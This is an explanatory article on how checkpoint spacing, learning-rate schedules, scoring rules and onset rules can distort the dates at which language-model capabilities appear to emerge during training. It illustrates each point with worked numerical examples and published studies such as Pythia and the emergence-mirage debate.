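# Measurement artifacts in dating when a capability emerges during training

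## What does it mean to date the emergence of a capability?

Dating the emergence of a capability means identifying the point in training when a model became able to do something it could not do before, such as adding three-digit numbers or continuing a repeated pattern. Researchers usually save copies of the model during training, test each copy, and estimate the date from the curve of scores. A sudden rise or flat stretch in the curve, or the date itself, can be a measurement artifact, meaning that it results from how the copies were saved and tested and does not match a change in the model.

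### The parts of a training run

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that text more probable. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

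Researchers give a position in training as a step number or as a token count, which is the number of steps times the number of sequences per batch times the sequence length. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models built for research on training. Each Pythia step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. The same step number can correspond to different token counts in different runs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models that both received 6.3 trillion tokens in their first phase, one in 3,000,000 steps and the other in 1,500,000, because the second used batches twice as large. At step 1,000,000, the first had received 2.1 trillion tokens and the second 4.2 trillion.

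A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. The learning rate scales how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate speeds up early progress but keeps the weights oscillating around good settings, while a lower rate lets them settle. Developers therefore plan how the rate will change over the run, and this plan is called the learning-rate schedule. Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, a short increase from near zero to the peak rate.

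After the warmup, a constant schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak. A step schedule drops the rate at a few fixed moments; *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) describes one that keeps the peak for 80% of the run, divides it by the square root of ten for the next 10%, and uses a tenth of the peak for the last 10%. A cosine schedule lowers the rate smoothly throughout the run. If the final rate is zero, the rate at step t of T is ½ × peak × (1 + cos(πt/T)). Warmup-stable-decay holds the peak for most of the run and then lowers the rate quickly. The table compares the four schedules in an invented run. It leaves out the warmup and assumes that warmup-stable-decay lowers the rate in a straight line over the last tenth of the run.

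| Schedule | Rate 25% through the run | 50% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% of peak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Step | 100% | 100% | 32% | 10% |
| Cosine | 85% | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), cosine was once the standard learning-rate schedule, but mainstream large runs have since adopted warmup-stable-decay, with stable phases that can last weeks or months. Liu and colleagues explain that a cosine schedule requires developers to fix the stopping point in advance, and that every intermediate checkpoint has already been through part of the decay. With warmup-stable-decay, developers can produce a finished model whenever they want by copying the main run and lowering the copy's learning rate to zero, while the main run continues at full rate. *The Hitchhiker's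 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the last 10–20% of steps as typical for the decay, though the LLM-jp-4 model with the larger step count used only 100,000 of the 3,000,000 steps in its first phase for decay.

### Emergence over training and emergence over model size

The word "emergence" entered common use in this field with a different meaning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Each point in their plots is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is the amount of computation used to train it. Models of the GPT-3 family, for instance, score close to zero on a short arithmetic test until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights), where the score rises sharply. This result identifies the model size at which the ability appears, not the training step. Wei and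 colleagues add that this size is not fixed, since better training data might lower it.

Emergence over training concerns one model at successive checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints is in one respect more controlled than comparing models of different sizes, because developers start each new size from fresh random weights, whereas a later checkpoint is the earlier one trained further on a known stretch of text. But the learning rate and the mix of data may both change partway through a run, which can confound the comparison.

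One finding by Biderman and colleagues can be located only by giving both model size and training step. They tested whether Pythia models did better on questions whose terms occurred more often in the training text. This link appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. They call this a phase change.

An emergence date is also specific to a particular training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten Pythia runs, each with a different random initialisation, at each of five small model sizes, and reports that capabilities emerged sharply and at random during training. A claim such as "This architecture learns the skill at step 20,000" is therefore about a distribution of dates, and a single run gives one sample from it.

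The average loss is a poor guide to when a capability emerges. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how many abrupt gains on individual skills can add up to a smooth overall loss curve when the skills arrive at different times. Their standard example is induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use earlier text for prediction improved sharply in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump.

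### Four choices between the weights and a date

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines an ability as an average score and includes the sequence of models, the distribution of test questions and the scoring function in the definition. Changing any of these changes the curve of scores. To date a capability, researchers must also choose a procedure that turns the curve into a single number, so a published date depends on four choices.

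A model's developers decide which checkpoints to save. Biderman and colleagues saved Pythia's starting weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. Nobody can tell from these checkpoints whether a skill appeared at step 600 or step 950.

The learning rate schedule determines the learning rate at each checkpoint. Liu and colleagues had two versions of their smaller model that had each trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. One came from the main run, which was still at its peak learning rate, and the other from a branch whose learning rate had just decayed to zero. The branch had improved quickly once its learning rate began to fall, so a researcher could date the same skill differently depending on which version they used.

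Whoever evaluates the checkpoints chooses the score. A thresholded score, such as exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, counts each item as right or wrong. A continuous score, such as the probability of the correct answer, moves with small changes in the model. The two can produce very different curves from the same checkpoints. Any score also carries sampling noise. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports benchmark results for 54 checkpoints and attributes the variation between successive points on three of the benchmarks as much to noise as to changes in capability. It therefore averages five checkpoints at a time.

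The remaining choice is the onset rule, which turns the scores into a single date, the onset. A common kind of rule picks the first checkpoint above 50%. It assumes that a capability arrives once and stays, which is not always true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models switched suddenly and repeatedly between shallow pattern-matching and genuine generalisation throughout pre-training, even while loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable. For a behaviour like that, a "first above" rule dates only the first of several arrivals.

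Some of these choices are easier to revisit than others. An outside researcher with the saved files can rescore every checkpoint and try ten onset rules in an afternoon or a week, but can't recover a checkpoint that the developers never saved. Changing the learning rate behind an existing checkpoint requires further training.

### Three errors

A scoring rule can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose a test offers two options per question, and on every question the probability a model gives to the correct option rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.60 over 50,000 steps. It is 0.48 at step 20,000 and 0.52 at step 30,000. If a researcher marks an answer right when the correct option is the more probable one, accuracy is 0% at step 20,000 and 100% at step 30,000, though the probability rose no faster between those checkpoints than at any other time.

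The reverse error makes a real transition, meaning a change in the model itself that is fast compared with the training around it, look gradual. In another invented run, a model's score on a bracket-matching test rises from 5% to 85% between steps 41,000 and 42,000, but the developers saved a checkpoint only every 30,000 steps. The plotted line climbs steadily from step 30,000 to step 60,000, thirty times more slowly than the model improved, so a reader would reasonably call the learning gradual.

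A threshold rule can give the wrong date for emergence even when the learning curve is accurate. Suppose a run has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and its score jumps from 8% to 46% between steps 50,000 and 51,000, then rises one point every 5,000 steps. A rule that picks the first checkpoint scoring at least 50% gives step 71,000, which is 20,000 steps after the jump that anyone looking at the curve would want to date.

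Learning rate decay can make a skill seem to emerge both more suddenly and later than it did. A high learning rate can make the weights oscillate, which lowers the score on a skill the model learned long before. When the rate falls, the score jumps, and a researcher who ignores the schedule will date the skill to the start of the decay.

### What the dates are for

How much a dating error matters depends on how the date is used. One use is attribution, which means tying a behaviour to a phase of training or to a dataset. Liu and colleagues trained on a broad corpus for 6.3 trillion tokens and then on a mixture with more mathematics and code for another 4.2 trillion. If a mathematical skill appeared at 8 trillion tokens, the second mixture would be a plausible cause, but if it appeared at 5 trillion, the mixture could not be the cause. An error of a trillion tokens would not change either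 conclusion, but it would make a date of 6.5 trillion useless for attribution. The error therefore has to be smaller than the distance from the onset to the nearest boundary between phases, and whether the change was sudden hardly matters.

Attributing a behaviour to particular documents requires much more. Biderman and colleagues released tools that reconstruct the exact text behind every Pythia checkpoint, but the regular checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so timing alone can't narrow the candidate documents further than that. Even an exact date would only identify candidates, without showing that any of them caused the behaviour. To test whether data caused a behaviour, Biderman and colleagues went back to checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training and reran the remainder with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Measured gender bias fell. Because the rest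 of the data and its order stayed the same, the change in pronouns was responsible for the drop, and they could show this without knowing when the bias emerged.

The other use is to support claims of precedence, that one capability or internal structure comes before another and perhaps makes it possible. Absolute dates matter little here, because an error that shifts both onsets equally doesn't change their order. But the two onsets usually come from different scores with different onset rules, so their errors do not cancel.

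*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is a useful example because it sets its criteria in advance. The precursor is a component that attends to the immediately preceding token, and it counts as formed when its score reaches 0.10. The capability is copying repeated random sequences, and it counts as present when the model's predictive advantage on the repeats reaches 2.0 nats (the unit of the loss described above). In the first generation of OLMo, a family of open models, the precursor scored 0.43 and the capability 0.71 nats at 8 billion training tokens, and the capability passed its threshold by 12 billion. In the second generation, the precursor scored 0.22 at 1 billion tokens with no sign of the capability, but the capability was present by 21 billion.

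I would trust the order more in the second generation than in the first.

With a capability threshold of 0.5 nats, the first generation's checkpoint at 8 billion tokens would have passed both tests, so it could not have separated them. The second generation's result holds for any threshold above zero. But because there is nothing between the two checkpoints, the lead could be anything from almost no tokens to about 20 billion.

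When one event happens long before another, errors in dating them are less likely to reverse their order, but it is also harder to claim that the first enabled the second. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks roughly how many dimensions a model uses to represent a task internally. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, that number collapsed within 32 steps on logical-deduction prompts and recovered by step 1,000, and the ability to solve them emerged about 49,000 steps later. No plausible dating error would reverse that order. But a gap of 49,000 steps, a third of the run, leaves room for many other causes, and the same early collapse occurred on seven easier benchmarks, where it gave no advance warning.

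Evidence that a mechanism enables a capability has to come from intervention, as it did for induction heads. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that the copying mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. Detecting that shift in timing still requires precise dates, because the original transition lasted about 2.5 billion tokens and only one of Pythia's regular checkpoints would fall within that window.

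## Can the scoring rule make gradual improvement look sudden?

Some scoring rules, such as exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, can make steady improvement look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. But some jumps remain when researchers rescore the same checkpoints with a continuous score, so a steep accuracy curve doesn't show whether the model itself changed suddenly.

### Exact match over several tokens

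Exact match gives one point if the whole answer matches the target and nothing otherwise. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the expected score is p^k. For a ten-token answer, the expected score is 0.001 at p = 0.5 and 0.60 at p = 0.95.

The table shows an invented run in which p rises by 0.05 every 10,000 steps. Each of the last three columns gives the expected exact-match score for a different answer length.

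| Step | One token (p) | Five tokens | Ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 40,000 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 60,000 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 80,000 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 90,000 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

On ten-token answers, the score rises by less than 3 points in the first 40,000 steps and by 49 points in the last 30,000. The score is p^k, where p is per-token accuracy and k is the answer length in tokens, so its slope is k × p^(k−1). With k = 10, a small gain in p raises the score by 0.02 times that gain when p is 0.5, and by 6.3 times that gain when p is 0.95.

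Answer length also changes the estimated date of emergence. Dating emergence to the first score of 50% gives about step 74,000 for five-token answers and step 87,000 for ten-token answers. A researcher might conclude that the model learned to produce long answers 13,000 steps after short ones, but in this run the model has a single underlying skill that improves at a constant rate.

A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions of ten tokens each, the expected number of right answers is 0.1 when p is 0.5 and 0.6 when p is 0.6. Even at the higher value, the model has about a 55% chance of getting every question wrong. The plotted score will often be exactly zero over the first 20,000 steps, so the model will appear to have no ability.

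Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) based their explanation of emergence in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* on this calculation. They acknowledge that the tokens of an answer are not really independent, but they found that the approximation matched the shape of the published curves. The independence assumption fails completely if a model either knows a procedure and gets all ten tokens right, or doesn't know it and gets all ten wrong. The exact-match score then equals p, and there is no distortion. Most tasks probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so p^k shows how much distortion is possible, and measuring the actual amount requires rescoring.

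### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice accuracy rises only when the correct option overtakes the highest-scoring wrong option. In the earlier two-option example, this happened on every question between the same two checkpoints. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a benchmark's accuracy jumps only if the correct option takes the lead on many of them at about the same time. Suppose the correct option's lead grows by 0.01 every 1,000 steps on every question, and the starting leads follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is 0.02, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% in about 5,000 steps. If it is 0.20, the rise takes about 51,000 steps, even though the model improves at the same rate. A test of near-identical items, such as sums of three-digit numbers, is therefore more likely to produce an apparent jump than a broad exam with easy and hard questions.

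### Answers that are right within a tolerance

When a model's answer is a number on a continuous scale, its accuracy depends on how close an answer must be to count as right. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) worked out exactly how that choice shapes the accuracy curve for one simple case in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does well on new examples only much later. Researchers often describe this as a sudden switch from memorising to understanding.

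In their setup, a "student" learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher". Both multiply a list of input numbers by weights and add up the results. The loss is the average squared error, and an answer counts as right if its squared error is below a chosen tolerance. The accuracy follows from the loss in three steps:

1. The student's error on an input is the sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by the gap between the student's weight and the teacher's. The inputs come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the error also has a normal distribution centred on zero.
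2. The variance of that error is its average square, which is the loss. The standard deviation is therefore the square root of the loss.
3. An answer is right when the error lies within √tolerance of zero. For a normal distribution, the probability of this is Erf(√tolerance / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1.

Substituting the square root of the loss for the standard deviation gives

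accuracy = Erf(√(tolerance / (2 × loss))).

The equation in the paper mistakenly puts a factor of 2 in front of the probability, but the final expression is correct. The table applies that expression to an invented run in which the loss falls tenfold every 10,000 steps.

| Step | Loss divided by tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.998 |
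| 40,000 | 0.01 | 1.000 |

Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the loss falls a hundredfold and accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.998. The next tenfold fall in loss adds only 0.002 to accuracy. Since accuracy depends only on the ratio of tolerance to loss, making the tolerance ten times stricter shifts the whole accuracy curve 10,000 steps later without changing the model.

The same formula accounts for the delay in grokking, which in this setup depends mainly on the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. When that ratio is 0.9, the loss on new examples late in training is about 380 times the loss on the training examples. Both losses fall at the same exponential rate, so accuracy on new examples reaches 95% later than training accuracy does. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Levi and colleagues used, their formula gives a delay of about 56,000 steps. They conclude that the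 apparent switch is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". The gap between the two losses is real, but nothing changes suddenly in the network when accuracy on new examples rises sharply.

This result doesn't extend to every case of grokking. Levi and colleagues point out that accuracy is a direct function of the loss only because their model is so simple. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) agree that accuracy curves mislead for tasks with numerical answers, because a researcher can produce a delay by choosing the metric. They refer to a demonstration in their appendix. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the training loss at step t is 1/t and the loss on new examples is always twice as large, so neither curve has a delayed drop. If high accuracy requires a loss of 0.001, the model reaches it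 at step 1,000 on the training examples and step 2,000 on new ones. If a stricter accuracy metric requires a loss a hundred times lower, the model reaches it at steps 100,000 and 200,000, and the delay grows from 1,000 steps to 100,000.

For this reason Kumar and colleagues looked for grokking in the loss, and found it there too. They trained a two-layer network to reproduce a polynomial, and the loss on new examples fell well after the training loss. They propose that the network first fits the training examples using the internal features it started with, and only later adapts those features to the task. When they reduced the scale of the network's output, which makes the features adapt sooner, the delay shrank and could disappear. A late jump in accuracy can therefore come with or without a late drop in loss, and researchers have to plot the loss to find out.

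### The argument about model size

Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation addressed claims that abilities emerge as models get larger. They argued that the probability of each correct token improves smoothly with size within a model family, and that scores such as exact match turn this into a jump. They tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs with token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. Under that score, performance improved smoothly with size.

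They also wrote more test questions to measure very low scores. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts. For other model families, they used published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

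The GPT-3 comparison has no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth line through its four points can't rule out a sudden change in that range. The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps can also miss large ones. It divides the total change in a score by the typical change between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last model scored 4.5 times as much as the one before it. This weakens the finding that at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods in BIG-Bench showed any emergence, though the count of hand-labelled abilities did not depend on the statistic.

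The arithmetic of p^k is the same when the horizontal axis shows training steps, but p may not improve smoothly during training. Schaeffer and colleagues based their premise of smooth improvement on evidence that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a smooth average can hide abrupt gains on single skills, as noted earlier. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still summarises the dispute in terms of model size, with accuracy jumping while token probabilities follow a smooth curve. Researchers have to rescore the checkpoints of a single run to find out whether the same pattern holds during training.

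### Rescoring the checkpoints of a single run

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and scored each one on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were two exams, one in English and one in Chinese, and two sets of math word problems. On these four, all three models stayed at the level of random guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed.

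The exams were MMLU, which has questions in subjects such as law and computer science, and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese. Both offer four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. To see whether the flat stretch came from the scoring rule, Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on both exams with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. On both scores the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached the same point.

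The Brier score can improve before a model has learned anything about the questions. A model that always gives the first of the four options a probability of 1 scores 0 on the quarter of questions where that option is correct and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. If it switches to giving each option a probability of 0.25, its score falls to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, even though its answers still don't depend on the question. The Brier scores in the experiment did fall before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as evidence of ability.

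Du and colleagues make the same objection to one of the results on model size. Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored Google's LaMDA models on BIG-Bench tasks and reported that the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because one of them would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on two options, 0.19 on four and 0.16 on five, and only the largest LaMDA model would beat guessing on the four tasks. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then reflect how evenly they spread probability across the options. This argument depends on an unconfirmed assumption about how the scores were computed, but it shows why plots of a continuous score need to mark the chance level.

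This experiment is good evidence that improvement on these exams had a starting point, but weak evidence that it was fast. The curves are flat and then climb gradually, and they are plotted against training loss. If they were plotted against tokens, the flat stretch would remain, but the climb would have a different slope, because the loss usually falls more slowly as training goes on. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the flat stretch on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points at 25% accuracy.

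Du and colleagues did not apply continuous scores to the mathematical word problems, which are scored by exact match on the final answer. A model writes out several steps of reasoning before it answers. If it has to get every step right, then under the p^k model its accuracy stays flat for a long time even when each step improves smoothly. The scoring rule could therefore still make gradual improvement look sudden in that half of the evidence.

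### A jump in a continuous probability

A blog post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), describes a much more sudden change within a run. The researchers gave Pythia models a string of numbers followed by the same string with its last token missing, and measured the probability of the missing token. In a 410-million-parameter model, that probability stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6. The post argues that thresholding can't explain the jump, because the probability is a continuous score.

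*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that the jump on the copying task took place between two neighbouring checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. All ten runs learned the task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. The paper reports similar jumps on three more tasks: repeating a word fragment from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

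The claim in the post needs one qualification, because a continuous score can also distort the pace of improvement. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so it changes slowly near either end, even when the model's internal preference for the correct token grows at a constant rate. The log-odds of a probability p, defined as the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), has no such limits. The next table shows an invented run in which the log-odds of the correct token rise by 2 every 10,000 steps.

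| Step | Log-odds | Probability | Loss on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.0003 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | −6 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| 20,000 | −4 | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| 30,000 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| 60,000 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The probability rises by 0.12 in the first 30,000 steps and by 0.76 in the next 20,000, so its curve is S-shaped even though the log-odds rise in a straight line. The loss falls almost in a straight line at first and flattens towards the end. So a probability that stays near zero and then rises is not enough to establish a transition.

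The speed of the rise is better evidence. If the probability was at most 0.05 at the checkpoint before the jump and 0.6 at the one after, the log-odds rose by at least 3.3 in 1,000 steps. A model that starts by guessing evenly among 50,000 possible tokens has initial log-odds of about −10.8. If its log-odds rose steadily from there to reach a probability of 0.6 by, say, step 70,000, they would gain only 0.16 per 1,000 steps. At that pace, going from 0.05 to 0.6 would take about 21 checkpoints, rather than the one it took in the Pythia run.

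So an S-shape can't explain the copying result unless the model was already well above 0.05 before the jump. The paper plots probabilities for the Pythia models, not log-odds, so the figure of 3.3 is an estimate based on the description "near zero". Pythia's checkpoints are public, so anyone could compute the log-odds directly.

The limits on a probability matter much less for the exams. On a four-option question, a model that guesses gives the correct option a probability of 0.25, which is far from 0. If the model's preference for the correct option over each of the others grows by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the probability rises to 0.35, which a large test would easily detect. The same growth would raise a token's probability from 0.001 to only 0.0016. The S-shape therefore can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, though it might explain one near zero on the copying task.

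A weak ability can also stay hidden at 25% accuracy if the model strongly prefers one answer letter regardless of the question, as it might early in training. In the example just given, adding a preference of 4 for the letter A on the same scale reduces the average probability of the correct option from 0.35 to 0.26, and the model picks A every time, so its accuracy is exactly 25%. When the preference fades, the ability appears in both scores, though it was there all along. The early fall in the Brier scores would fit a fading preference, but Du and colleagues did not test for one. A researcher could do this by measuring how much the log-odds of each letter rise when it is the correct answer.

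### Changes inside the network

If the score can mislead, researchers can also check for a transition by looking at what changed in the weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. The researchers took the checkpoint just before the jump and made one head at a time use its attention pattern from the checkpoint just after. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 highest-ranked heads together, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the gain from the jump.

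This shows that the rest of the network was largely ready and that the missing part was attention to the right positions. It doesn't show how quickly the heads changed within those 1,000 steps. The same substitution would probably also help between two checkpoints of a gradual run, though the gap would be smaller. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the prompt they were testing, so the recovery is mainly evidence about that prompt. For different copying prompts, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

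The paper's stronger evidence for abrupt learning comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the researchers could follow the loss on each output separately. In one task, the network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits add up to an odd or an even number. The loss on each output stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. One drop happened between steps 2,500 and 3,000, as two attention heads went from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating on the right input bits. A scoring threshold can't produce this pattern, because the score is the loss itself. The limits on a probability can't produce it either, because a network guessing between two values gives each a probability of 0.5, which is where a probability responds most to a change in log-odds.

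The researchers then biased the network's attention towards the correct bits from the start. The flat stretches disappeared and the loss fell almost at once. In a harder version, where each output depends on eight bits, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but the network learned the task in under 1,000 with the bias. The wait before the drop was therefore the time the network needed to find the right attention pattern.

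Other studies of abrupt learning also avoid using accuracy as a metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responds to Schaeffer and colleagues by tracking continuous measures inside the network, and reports that they change discontinuously. Researchers also found that BERT, an earlier language model, acquired knowledge of syntax abruptly as specific attention heads formed. These models are all fairly small. The Pythia models in the copying experiment had at most 410 million parameters, and the paper on that experiment leaves open whether larger models learn more complex abilities in the same way.

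A benchmark average can rise gradually even when the score on each question jumps suddenly. The Pythia researchers tested one prompt at a time because different prompts for the same task jumped at different points in training. They suggest that the model may learn how to copy and when to copy separately, and that the second could arrive earlier for some prompts than for others. If ten prompts each jump from 0 to 1, one every 2,000 steps, their average rises by 0.1 at a time over 18,000 steps, which would look like steady progress at the usual resolution of a plot. A continuous score does not fix this, because the smoothing comes from the averaging. Researchers who want to know whether a skill arrived suddenly should therefore plot individual questions as well as the mean, and report the spread of dates along with the date for the whole benchmark.

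## How much does the date depend on the rule for calling an onset?

Two reasonable onset rules can give dates thousands of steps apart for the same skill, even when applied to the same score curve. They can also give different orders for when two skills emerged. The gap between dates is larger for skills that rise slowly, because a slow rise contains more steps that could count as the start.

### Four rules

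Let f(t) be the score at step t. The simplest rule is the first crossing, where the researcher picks a threshold c and the onset is the smallest t at which f(t) ≥ c. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses no numerical threshold and defines the onset as the first step at which the model ranks the correct token above every other. Because only saved checkpoints are available, the date is halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

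The midpoint rule fits an S-shaped curve to all the scores and takes the point halfway up. A common choice is the logistic curve,

f(t) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w)),

where low and high are the levels before and after the rise, m is the midpoint and w is the width. The onset is m.

The acceleration rule finds the sharpest upward bend. For a chosen distance Δ, the onset is the t that maximises

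[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the previous Δ steps.

A change-point rule splits the record in two at the place where the parts differ most. In a simple version, the onset is the t that maximises

|mean score after t − mean score up to t|.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) use another rule in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They fit three straight segments to the curve, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and date the onset to the first bend.

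### Two skills that swap places

In an invented run, two skills rise from 0% to 100% along logistic curves. Skill A has a midpoint of 10,000 steps and a width of 2,000. Skill B has a midpoint of 9,000 and a width of 4,000, so it rises half as fast. A logistic curve with midpoint m and width w crosses a threshold c at step m + w × ln(c/(1 − c)). At a 90% threshold, the logarithm is about 2.2, so A crosses at 10,000 + 2.2 × 2,000, or about step 14,400. The table shows when each skill's onset falls under each rule.

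| Rule | Skill A | Skill B | Earlier skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing of 10% | 5,600 | 200 | B |
| First crossing of 50%, or midpoint | 10,000 | 9,000 | B |
| First crossing of 90% | 14,400 | 17,800 | A |
| Greatest acceleration, Δ = 1,000 | 7,300 | 3,700 | B |
| Change point, record of 20,000 steps | 10,000 | 8,300 | B |
| Change point, record of 40,000 steps | 7,500 | 3,600 | B |

Skill B starts improving before skill A but finishes later. The curves cross at step 11,000, where both skills score 62%, so any threshold below 62% puts B first and any threshold above it puts A first. Both orders are valid, but they support different claims. The 90% dates would seem to support the claim that B depends on A, but the curves count against it, because B had already reached 10% when A was still below 1%.

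The acceleration rule dates a logistic curve about 1.3 widths before its midpoint, so it shifts the date earlier by more steps for slow skills than for fast ones. The change-point date depends on when the record ends. If the run continues to step 40,000, most of the scores are close to 100%, so the mean after the split stays high even if the split moves earlier. An earlier split lowers the mean before it, so the best split for A shifts from step 10,000 to step 7,500, even though the model learned A in the same way. The usual form of the statistic also multiplies the difference between the two means by a factor that shrinks when either part is short. With that factor, A's date moves by less than 500 steps.

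The unit of time can also reverse the order of onsets in different runs. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form at a step close to e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the sequence length. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps (46 million tokens) for batches of 16 and 780 steps (407 million tokens) for batches of 512. Induction heads therefore form earlier in the large-batch run when time is measured in steps, but later when it is measured in tokens.

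### Noise and lost skills

Noise makes the onset date too early if the rule is to take the first checkpoint above the threshold. Each checkpoint shortly before the true crossing has some chance of scoring above the threshold by luck, and the rule picks the first one that does. Taking the last checkpoint below the threshold makes the date too late, because checkpoints shortly after the crossing can score below it by luck.

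Suppose researchers score skill B every 100 steps, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Without noise, B crosses 50% at step 9,000. With noise, the first checkpoint above 50% typically comes at about step 8,200 and the last one below 50% at about step 9,800. Scoring B more often moves both dates further from step 9,000, because each extra checkpoint is another chance for noise to push a score across 50%. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces both errors. The average of the two dates is also close to the truth here, because the errors are symmetric.

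A plateau just below the threshold is riskier. If a model's true score stays at 40% for 30 checkpoints with the same noise, the chance that at least one checkpoint measures above 50% is about one half. A first-crossing rule could then date the onset to a period when the skill was not improving.

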